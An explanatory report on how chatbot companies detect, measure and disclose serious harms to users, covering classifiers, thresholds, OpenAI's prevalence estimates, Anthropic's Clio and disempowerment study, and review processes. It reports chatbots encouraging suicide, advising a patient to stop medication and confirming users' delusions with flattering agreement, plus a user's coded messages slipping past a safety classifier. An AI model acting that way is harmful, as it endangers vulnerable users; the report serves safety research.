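# How AI companies detect and disclose serious harms to individual users

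## What counts as a serious harm to a user, and who can see it

An AI chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. OpenAI says that ChatGPT, its chatbot and the best known, had about 900 million weekly users by early 2026. People use chatbots for homework and office work, and also for help with personal troubles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 reported using AI tools for mental health support at least once a week.

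Some chatbot conversations have preceded a suicide, a psychotic breakdown or an attack on another person. The company running the chatbot often has the best record of what was said. It also mostly decides for itself what to search that record for, what to do about a worrying conversation, and whom to tell.

### The main kinds of harm

Suicide and self-harm have drawn the most attention. *'Tell Everyone:' A Man Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT* (Cole, 2026) describes the case of Austin Gordon, who died at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

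*Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) is a useful early collection of cases involving the other kinds of harm, compiled by a psychiatrist and a student from papers and press stories. ("Iatrogenic" is the medical word for harm caused by treatment.) In one case of delusion, a man with no history of mental illness came to believe he was living in a simulated world and followed the chatbot's instruction to keep contact with friends and family to a minimum. For sexual exploitation of minors, the report includes a federal lawsuit accusing Character.AI, which hosts role-play characters, of exposing an 11-year-old girl to explicit content. In a case of dangerous medical advice, exchanges with ChatGPT persuaded a woman with severe mental illness that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop her medication. A user's conversations can also lead to violence.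 A man with severe mental illness became convinced that his chatbot companion was dead and attacked a member of his family, and police shot him.

The collection is, by its own account, anecdotal, because in mid-2025 nobody was monitoring such harms systematically. Some of the cases are allegations in lawsuits. The cases show what kinds of harm to look for, but not how common each kind is.

Drug regulators have a working definition of *serious* harm. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) classes a harmful event as serious if it results in death, threatens life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting or significant disability, or is a birth defect. The guideline also includes "important medical events", such as developing a dependency, that on medical judgement endanger the patient or need treatment to prevent one of those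 outcomes. An event is "life-threatening" only if the patient was at risk of death at the time, not if a more severe version might have caused death.

Much of this carries over to chatbots. A suicide attempt that puts someone in hospital would qualify, as would an admission for psychosis. A written plan with no attempt would qualify only on medical judgement. But the medical test misses some harms. A sexual conversation with a child may lead to no medical event, though few people would call it minor. Losing a job or a marriage during a delusional episode isn't a medical event either. Drug safety monitoring also focuses on harm to the person who took the drug, while the victim of a user's violence never used the product. A company that used the drug list unchanged would miss all or most cases of two of the five kinds of harm above.

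### Adverse event, incident, hazard and near miss

An *adverse event* is a harmful event that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. The term comes from medicine, where the European Medicines Agency uses it for "any untoward medical occurrence in a patient exposed to a medicinal product". The definition leaves out cause so that people can record an event before anyone has established what caused it, but this means they will also record many coincidences. Among hundreds of millions of chatbot users, some will die by suicide in any given week for reasons unconnected with the chatbot.

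The usual definition of an AI *incident* comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines it as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Harm to health explicitly includes psychological harm, and "use" includes misuse. Because the definition covers a series of events, small incidents can add up to a serious one, which matters for a delusion that builds over months. An incident is serious if it involves a death or serious harm to someone's health, though each jurisdiction may set a different threshold under this definition, and legislators have done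 so.

"Leads to" implies a causal link, however indirect, and usually nobody can show one at the start. In its working sense, *incident* therefore also covers an event in which someone alleges that an AI system's behaviour or use contributed to harm. The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a form with 29 fields, seven of them compulsory. In one of the compulsory fields, the reporter states how the system relates to the event by choosing one or more options, including direct cause, contributing factor and failure to act. The reporter therefore has to give an opinion about cause in the first report. Drug regulators, by contrast, treat an event that a patient or doctor reports unprompted as a suspected reaction even if the reporter has said nothing about cause.

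The OECD defines a *hazard* as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. It counts a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, as a hazard. A hazard can also be an ongoing condition, such as a flaw in how a company trained its model.

Drug safety uses "near miss" more narrowly, for a medication error that never reached a patient. The chatbot equivalent would be a dangerous reply that a filter stopped before the user saw it. The OECD's wording also covers a dangerous reply that the user read and ignored. Companies can count blocked replies from their own systems, but to count ignored ones they would have to know what the user did next. The review *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and sets out seven basic design choices, including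 whether a reporting scheme covers near misses or only harm that has happened.

### Sign, reply and outcome

People often confuse three things that need separate records. A *sign* is something in the user's messages that suggests distress or danger. A *harmful reply* is model output that encourages, instructs or validates when it should not, or fails to discourage when it should. An *outcome* is what happens in the user's life.

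Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2025 US users had about 12 million conversations in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and that in about 4 million of these the chatbot encouraged the thoughts or failed to discourage them. But they found only six individual cases for that year in one public database of AI incidents and three in another.

None of these numbers is solid. Mengesha and colleagues got the first two by applying OpenAI's published rates for ChatGPT to every chatbot. The rate of bad replies came from conversations that OpenAI had described as "challenging", so it probably overstates how often ordinary ones go wrong. The database counts are surely too low, because the databases depend on news coverage. Even with better measurement, the three numbers would still differ, because most people who write about suicide do not die by it, whatever reply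 they get. Reporting the 12 million signs as 12 million harms would greatly overstate the toll, and counting only the handful of cases in the news would greatly understate it.

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, started instead with outcomes. They analysed 185 unverified accounts of mental harm sent to a support group, the Human Line Project, 90 of them from relatives, friends and others close to the person. Clinicians found delusions in 102 accounts, and found the chatbot validating the belief in only 50 of those. The other 52 accounts don't establish that the chatbot's replies were harmless. The form for relatives and friends had no question about what the chatbot had said, and Morrin and colleagues warn against assuming that something didn't happen because an account doesn't mention it.

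The raters in their study agreed completely on which four accounts described a suicide. Their agreement was moderate on delusions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and lower on harm to others, at 0.27. A company that wants consistent records will need written criteria for delusion and violence far more than for death.

The distinction is useful in hard cases. Suppose a user writes that she wants to die and gets replies that any clinician would approve of. Her message is a sign, but the replies were good and the outcome is unknown, so the case is neither an incident nor a near miss. If a company counted such cases as either, its product would look worse the more often people in trouble turned to it. If the user later dies, her death is a serious adverse event because it followed her use of the chatbot. It becomes an incident only if someone shows or alleges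 that the chatbot contributed.

Real replies often mix proper warnings with harmful answers, so a single label for a whole conversation loses important information. At the inquest into the death of Luca Walker, an English teenager who had used ChatGPT on his last night, the coroner said that the chatbot "does seem to be applying an element of worry" but "certainly doesn't stop the conversation". Bridgehead, an index of press quotations, reproduces the remarks from the Guardian.

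Psychiatric Times describes a psychiatrist who posed as a desperate 14-year-old to ten chatbots and found that several urged suicide. No child was involved, so this was only a hazard. If a real 14-year-old had received the same replies and never logged in again, the company could not tell whether the child had died. The OECD uses the term *serious hazard* for events that could plausibly lead to death or serious harm. That seems the right provisional label for a harmful reply with no known outcome, provided someone keeps the case open.

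If a user dies after chats that nobody flagged, the death is an adverse event as soon as anyone connects it to the chats. Whether it also fits another category depends on what is in the log. The person may have written nothing alarming. The classifier, the program that sorts conversations, may have missed plain signs, or the signs may have been scattered over weeks so that no single message stood out. In the last two cases, the OECD's "failure to act" may fit, since it covers a system that did not detect or respond to a problem people expected it to handle. The argument will then be about what people expected, and a company that has advertised a safeguard will find it hard to say that nobody expected it to work.

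### Who sees what

The company has the conversation, but its staff may not have read it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. The company also doesn't usually learn what happened to the user. When someone stops sending messages, the log looks the same whether that person recovered, moved to a competitor's product or died.

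Families see the outcome, but it is mostly luck if they also see the conversations. The widow of a Belgian man who died in 2023 had his chat logs and shared them with the press, according to Wikipedia. The parents in the Raine case were able to describe their son's conversations in their complaint, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims*. Luca Walker's parents told his inquest that they had not known he was struggling, and only police forensic work revealed his use of ChatGPT, according to Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide*, an automated news summary.

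Doctors see the patient but learn about the chatbot only if somebody mentions it, and the patient may be a poor witness. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, loss of insight, meaning that the patient was unaware of being ill, was reported 38 percentage points more often when someone other than the patient gave the account. People in the middle of a delusion tend not to recognise it, but the gap may also arise because relatives report the worse cases.

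Coroners have legal powers to demand evidence, but they may still not get it. *Leo Barber* (Gritt, 2025) reports on the death of a 16-year-old who had used a web forum about suicide. Gritt, an assistant coroner in London, tried to get the boy's online records from Google through Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and received nothing. As he understood Google's position, its US company held the data and US law forbade handing it over. Gritt took no view on whether that was right. Police could look into the boy's activity only because his parents could supply what they believed were his usernames and passwords. Without these, Gritt wrote, his investigation would have been "frustrated and incomplete". The case involved no chatbot, but the same difficulty could arise with any chatbot company that keeps its logs in the United States.

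Regulators may not see serious harms to users. Mengesha and colleagues describe the existing duties to report AI incidents as narrow and fragmented. Several US states had to subpoena OpenAI to investigate the safety of ChatGPT's users, the Associated Press reported in June 2026 (*OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

Drug safety reporting also has to combine information held by different people. A report on a medicine needs at least four things before a company can submit it: a harmful event (or another notable occurrence, such as an overdose), a suspected product, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. Relatives and friends can be reporters, and a medically trained coroner counts as a health professional. With chatbots, the company knows which product and account were involved, but the family knows what happened and to whom, so there is no case to study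 until somebody connects the two.

### Detecting a harm and disclosing it

A company *detects* a harm when it finds that a conversation or an outside report points to one, and *discloses* it when it tells someone. It can detect many harms without telling anyone, or publish totals without having helped any of the people counted in them. Failures of detection and disclosure can look identical from outside. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report on alerts that parents did not get. The result for a parent is the same whether a classifier missed the sign or the message was never sent, but the two failures need different fixes.

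Information about a serious harm has six likely recipients, who need different things. The *user* may get a crisis referral notice, which points to a helpline, and might also want to know that a stranger has read the conversation. *Family* and *police* can act only if they know who the person is, so telling them reduces the user's privacy the most. Whether a company should call the police became a public argument after the 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. A *regulator* may want individual cases as well as totals. *Researchers* can often work from conversations without names, but so far they have often had to work without any conversations, as Morrin and colleagues did. The *public* mostly gets totals, such as those in the first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in October 2026.

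A company first decides which harms count, then scans conversations for signs of them. Staff review the flagged conversations and decide what to do and whom to tell. Reports from users, families and clinicians supply outcomes missing from the logs, and outside researchers check the evidence. No one can judge with much confidence whether the chatbot contributed to a harm until these steps are done. Publication follows, as do the duties under US chatbot laws, general AI laws and the laws of other countries.

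## Scanning conversations for signs of harm

Some signs of danger appear only in a chat log. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before her death but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Only the company could have noticed, and because it has hundreds of millions of users, it needs software to read the messages.

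Companies scan conversations as they happen so they can show a helpline number or call in a human reviewer. They also scan samples of past conversations to estimate how common a sign of harm is. The same classifier can do both. A false flag on a live conversation wastes a reviewer's time or intrudes on the user, while false flags in an estimate can make a rare problem look several times as common as it is.

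### Writing the categories

Someone has to define "signs of psychosis" before software can look for them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes five steps: define the types of harm, begin measuring them, have outside clinicians review the definitions, change the model or product, and measure again. The resulting guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, describe the features of sensitive conversations and of good and bad replies to them. The taxonomy for emotional reliance, for instance, distinguishes healthy use from exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being.

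*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by university researchers, gives a more detailed public account of the drafting. The team, which included a psychiatrist, worked on 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They read logs and drew up 53 candidate codes, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts" or "chatbot claims to be sentient". They then labelled some messages by hand, had a language model label the same ones, and looked at where the two disagreed. After three rounds they had 28 codes, each with up to 12 examples of what does and doesn't fit, and why. The model needed many revisions of the codes before it could tell role-play from sincere statements.

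Categories also go out of date. *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies* (2026) describes how researchers expanded a Canadian crisis service's scheme for labelling text conversations from 19 labels to 39 after consulting the service's frontline responders, who had noticed new themes over the previous year. A chatbot company also needs to revise its categories, but each revision makes new figures harder to compare with old ones.

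### Turning a written policy into a classifier

The older way to build a classifier is to train a program on thousands of labelled messages. The newer way is to give a general language model the written policy and ask it whether a message fits. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced safety policies that outside developers can use in this newer way. The policies are written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that developers can download and run themselves.

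A model prompted with a written policy is quicker to change than a trained classifier, because staff can edit the policy without retraining, but it may be less accurate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports OpenAI's caution that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better on complex or nuanced risks. Running a large model on every message is also expensive, so companies commonly run a cheap screen on all messages and a slower, better check on the ones it flags.

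In December 2025, Anthropic described a small model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai, its chatbot service, for moments when a user might need support. The model flags possible suicidal thoughts, as well as fiction about suicide or self-harm, and the user then sees a banner with helplines. Flagging fiction makes sense when the only consequence is a banner that a novelist can ignore, but it would make much less sense if a flag led to a call to the police.

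Research reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to point users to help. The chatbot therefore can't be relied on to act, but a separate classifier can trigger the banner whatever the chatbot writes.

### Choosing a threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and the company sets the threshold at which it flags a message or user. A lower threshold flags more true cases and more false ones. When true cases are rare, the false ones quickly outnumber them.

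When true cases are rare, a classifier that sounds accurate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is a true case, and that a classifier flags 90% of true cases (its recall) and correctly leaves 99% of other people unflagged (its specificity). Among a million people, it would flag 90 of the 100 true cases and about 10,000 other people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the specificity would have to be about 99.99%. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

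A second check on the flagged people can remove many of the false cases. If another classifier had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, 81 true cases and about 100 false ones would remain. In practice, the errors are not independent. If one classifier wrongly flags a suicide scene in a novel, the next probably will too. People then have to review the remaining cases, and the Pulitzer Center found that a tiny team at OpenAI was already unable to keep up.

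The right threshold for flagging depends on what happens to the flagged conversations. Moore and colleagues had their model score each message from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted a code. They usually counted a score of 7 or more as a match, but required 9 for the codes about suicide and violence because they wanted few false positives. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental health support. They accepted more false positives in order to miss fewer people, because clinicians were going to read the flagged conversations anyway.

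### Sampling, and checking against human judgement

People who read only the flagged conversations can measure precision, the share of flags that are correct. They can't measure recall, the share of true cases that were flagged, because any missed cases are in the conversations they didn't read. To measure it, they need to read some unflagged conversations too, preferably without knowing which ones were flagged. This is slow when true cases are rare. If 0.15% of conversations contain a given sign of harm, clinicians would have to read about 67,000 random ones to find 100 true cases.

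Most of the Ash audit's authors work for Slingshot, the company that makes Ash, but the audit describes its misses in unusual detail. The team drew 20,000 random sessions from September and December 2025 and had a language model judge each one four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. For September, the team flagged any session with at least one positive verdict. For December, it required three, because none of the 318 September sessions with only one or two positive verdicts had involved a user at risk who got no help.

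The judge flagged 800 sessions, 456 of which Ash's live safety classifier had already caught. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed suicide or self-harm content in 80. The chatbot had given crisis resources without prompting from the classifier in 77 of those 80, but not in the other three, which were self-harm conversations. Stamatis and colleagues present this as a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%.

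That is a fair measure of whether users saw a helpline number, but it doesn't measure detection well. The live classifier found at most 85% of the true cases in this set (456 of 536), assuming all 456 sessions it caught were true cases. A company that used such a classifier to decide which conversations a person should read would have missed the other 80.

Clinicians also read 600 randomly drawn sessions, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and found six true cases. The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless sessions, which gives a precision of 54.5% and a specificity of 99.2%. With only six true cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 54% to 100%. People come to Ash for mental health support, so true cases were relatively common, at 1% of the sample. If only 0.15% of sessions were true cases, precision would fall to about 15% at the same specificity.

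Human raters don't always agree with each other either. Moore and colleagues compared their model's labels with human labels on 560 messages and found 77.9% accuracy and a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, close to the agreement among the human raters (0.61 on a related measure). Two of the researchers then read every message the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal labels but only 82 of the 133 violent ones, so nearly four in ten violence flags were wrong, even with the strict threshold. For this reason, Moore and colleagues recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about any published proportion that comes from a language model's labels.

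### Signs that build up over time

A question about the maximum dose of a medicine is ordinary on its own, but not if the user wrote the night before that she wanted to die. Software that looks at only one message or conversation at a time will miss the connection.

Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who had made up a code. Shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours stood for the level of danger, with red meaning "about to do it". When the user later sent only the symbols and colours, the safety classifier did not react. Most people don't write in code, but *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) notes that people in crisis may express distress in metaphors or hide it on purpose because of stigma.

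The problem is worse for delusions, which build slowly. The 19 logs that Moore and colleagues studied contained 4,761 separate conversations, about 250 per person, and half of those conversations had 14 messages or fewer. They gave their labelling model each message with only the three before it, which was enough to label the message but not to detect that someone was getting steadily worse.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions or emotional dependence.

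In OpenAI's tests, safe replies improved by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those about harming others. When the warning signs were spread across separate conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. These figures are hard to use because OpenAI did not give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests measured how the chatbot replied in difficult invented conversations, not how many real users in danger it recognised. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more here because a false note that someone has talked of suicide could affect replies in later conversations.

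Linking conversations requires a company to keep a record about a person's mental state for longer. The company can reduce the privacy risk by setting a short retention period and narrowly limiting how the record is used, as OpenAI says it has done, but it will still miss signs that are months apart.

### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of severe distress, along with measures of how well a new version of GPT-5 replied to them.

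| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI counted among users | Possible signs of a mental health emergency | Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT |
| Share of users active in a week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| People, at 800 million weekly users | about 560,000 | about 1.2 million | about 1.2 million |
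| Estimated fall in substandard replies, real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies against the older GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% (677 replies) | 52% (630 replies) | 42% (507 replies) |
| Score on hard automated tests, previous and new GPT-5 | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

The press immediately converted OpenAI's percentages into numbers of users. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) is typical. Adding the figures for different signs of harm would count some users more than once, and OpenAI did not say how many users show more than one kind.

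OpenAI's user and message rates for suicide measure different things. OpenAI counted users who showed explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, but it counted messages that contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Converting a weekly rate into a monthly or yearly one also requires knowing how often the same people reappear. If 0.15% of users show explicit indicators each week, the share over a year could be slightly higher or many times higher.

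OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers. It said its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change, and that later figures may not be comparable with these. It also cautioned that the scores in the last row of the table come from conversations chosen to be hard, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary replies go wrong.

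Clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether the chatbot's reply was desirable. They were not judging whether the user was at risk, so this agreement rate doesn't show how accurate the 0.07% and 0.15% figures are. It is also raw agreement, which includes agreement by chance. If clinicians disapproved of half the replies, two people guessing at random would still agree half the time. The reported improvements should be read with some caution, because two experts looking at the same reply disagreed up to 29% of the time about whether it was good.

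The post omits the recall and specificity of the system behind the prevalence estimates, so readers cannot judge how accurate they are. OpenAI also did not explain whether it had already corrected the estimates for false flags. Any error in these estimates carries over into Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of 12 million US conversations.

OpenAI's May 2026 post contains no new rates, and Anthropic gave none for its suicide classifier in December 2025. Later figures from companies mostly measure something else, such as the 1% of Ash sessions with suicide or self-harm content, or Anthropic's counts of vulnerable users, described below. None of these can be compared with OpenAI's to show which chatbot has more users in trouble. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that develops shared guidance for the industry, points out that chatbot products detect and evaluate risk in different and often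 opaque ways.

### Correcting a measured rate

When a company knows its classifier's error rates, it can correct for them. The measured rate is made up of true cases that the classifier found and harmless users whom it flagged by mistake:

measured = recall × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true = (measured + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

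This example uses a measured rate of 0.15%, the same as OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning, and a recall of 80%. The recall figure is invented because OpenAI has not published its error rates.

| Specificity | True rate | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 99.85% | 0% | none |
| 99.9% | 0.063% | about 0.5 million |
| 99.95% | 0.125% | about 1 million |
| 100% | 0.188% | about 1.5 million |

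A change of 0.05 percentage points in specificity doubles the estimate. At 99.85%, false flags alone would produce the whole 0.15%, even if nobody were in danger. Recall matters less. Lowering it from 80% to 60%, with specificity at 99.95%, would raise the estimate from about 1 million to 1.3 million.

A classifier's specificity can also be lower for users than for messages. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless messages, and a single flag is enough to count the user. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has about a 1% chance of being wrongly counted. An estimate of how many users are affected therefore needs error rates for users, measured over the same period as the estimate.

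Measuring specificity this precisely is hard. Among 10,000 harmless users, a classifier would wrongly flag about ten at 99.9% specificity and about five at 99.95%, and chance could hide the difference. The 594 harmless sessions in the Ash audit gave a confidence interval from 98.1% to 99.7%, which is far too wide to detect a difference this small.

An easier way is to have people review a random sample of the *flagged* users and measure precision, the share who are true cases. The true rate is then the measured rate times precision, divided by recall. In the example above, precision would be about 33% at a specificity of 99.9% and about 67% at 99.95%. A few hundred careful reviews would be enough to distinguish the two. The company would still have to estimate recall from unflagged conversations, but an error there would affect the result less. Publishing precision alongside a prevalence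 figure would make that figure much more useful.

### Summaries in place of readers

Classifiers find only the kinds of use that someone has already defined. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built to find kinds that nobody has defined, without staff reading people's conversations.

Clio starts with a large sample of conversations. A language model briefly describes aspects of each one, such as its topic or the user's task, and leaves out private details. The system converts each description into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that similar descriptions get similar lists, and a standard algorithm uses these to sort the descriptions into groups. A model gives each group a title and summary. Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse, from "writing assistance" down to very specific tasks.

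To protect privacy, Clio also discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and another model reads the summaries and removes any that still reveal private information. Tamkin and colleagues found no groups with private data in an audit of 5,000 conversations. On 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew in advance, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

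Tamkin and colleagues concede that they can't mathematically guarantee privacy, because Clio's summaries are free text, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from such summaries. For safety work, Anthropic doesn't apply the minimum group size or the final audit, and it can trace results back to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff may then read the flagged conversations. Clio can describe how millions of people use a chatbot without anyone reading their chats, but when Anthropic uses it for enforcement, it works more like ordinary monitoring with a better search tool.

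Clio is also useful for checking classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared the average rating for each group with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged it. Groups with higher ratings were generally flagged more often (a correlation of 0.71). But the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had flagged only 31% of a group of "unconstrained" role-plays on sensitive themes. Knowing which kinds of conversation the classifiers get wrong is more useful for fixing them than a single error rate. However, the method assumes that the model's ratings are right, and the model and the classifiers may make the same mistakes.

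Clio's main weakness in detecting harm to individuals is that it looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't useful for rare but serious cases. The minimum group size, which protects users' privacy, makes this worse in published results. If 20 people were developing the same unusual delusion, the minimum could exclude them.

Anthropic has also used Clio to study emotional conversations, which make up 2.9% of Claude's use, according to a figure Moore and colleagues cite. Anthropic found that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching or counselling conversations, mostly for safety reasons, and that users' mood typically became more positive as conversations went on. It took the improved mood as a sign that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns. But this is weak evidence about delusions, because people may also feel better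 after Claude praises their grand theories.

### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked directly for that problem in *Who's in Charge?*, a later study of 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They searched for "disempowerment", where a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. A transcript seldom shows whether that happened, so they mostly rated the *potential* for it as none, mild, moderate or severe. In severe "reality distortion", for instance, the chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information. They also rated four conditions that might raise the risk, such as the user's vulnerability and attachment to the chatbot.

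A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest against written criteria and summarised its findings, and the researchers used Clio's grouping method to study the patterns. The screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

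Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk in those about relationships and health, and it would fall if more programmers signed up, even if nothing improved for other users.

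Usually the user proposed the false belief, the chatbot agreed, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user then built on it. The chatbot rarely invented the belief itself. In most groups of these conversations, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had accepted a distortion, for example by acting on a false belief. One group of about 50 cases included users who had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, with consequences such as financial loss and legal trouble. Most users in this group still expressed their false beliefs and no regret. Another 0.018% of conversations contained signs that users had acted against their own values. Often, they had sent a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it.

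Sharma and colleagues think these last two rates are probably too low, since people often don't return to report what happened. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false flags would raise the measured rates. If the rating process wrongly labelled only 1 conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. The narrow confidence intervals around the rates cover only sampling error, not errors by the model. Sharma and colleagues themselves warn against reading the results as precise estimates.

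They also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, particularly after May 2025. The rise coincided with new Claude models, but it was gradual. Users may have become more willing to disclose their troubles, or different users may have started to leave feedback. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

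Users gave conversations with disempowerment potential more thumbs up than average. This held even when a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, but not when users had acted against their values. A feedback button therefore can't replace scanning for delusions, because a company that waits for complaints will hear least about users who are losing touch with reality.

### What scanning misses

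A company can only scan conversations it still has. A live classifier can read a chat before the user deletes it, but once the text is gone, the company can't rescan it with a better classifier. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to use feedback data to look back over a year, and that data overrepresents people who click feedback buttons. They also studied each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person from one to the next. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic retains nothing, and Clio excludes their conversations even in safety investigations.

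Many people also use a model through another company's product. If a small firm builds a companion app on a large company's model, the large company receives the messages but may not know which ones come from the same person, how old that person is, or what the app has promised. Under OpenAI's *CSAM guidance*, which covers child sexual abuse material, developers are responsible for making sure their users comply with the law. When a company lets anyone download its model, it receives no messages from the downloaded copies. The consumer figures from OpenAI and Anthropic exclude all of this traffic, some of which may come from products with weaker safeguards and more vulnerable users.

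Even a complete conversation log seldom shows what happened to the user afterwards. Sharma and colleagues could tell that someone had left a partner only if that person came back and mentioned it. Otherwise, a company depends on someone reporting what happened. Anthropic has a separate procedure for safety concerns that come from user reports or third-party referrals rather than from its automated detection.

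## Reviewing flagged conversations and deciding whom to tell

True cases are so rare that most flags are false, so someone should read a flagged conversation before the company does anything that could hurt the user. That reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or have the company tell someone outside the company. OpenAI has published an outline of how it makes these decisions for ChatGPT. Its past decisions look worse in lawsuits, though much of what the lawsuits allege is still unproven.

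### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post from 28 April, describes the company's review process. Automated systems first look for rule-breaking and signs of danger, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with a list of known ones. When these systems flag something, trained staff read it along with the surrounding conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time, because software can pick up an alarming phrase but miss what the user meant by it.

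The reviewers may dismiss the flag, decide that the user has broken the rules, or pass the case on for closer review. If the violation justifies a ban, OpenAI tries to cut off access immediately, close the user's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI discloses most enforcement, including bans for violence, only to the user.

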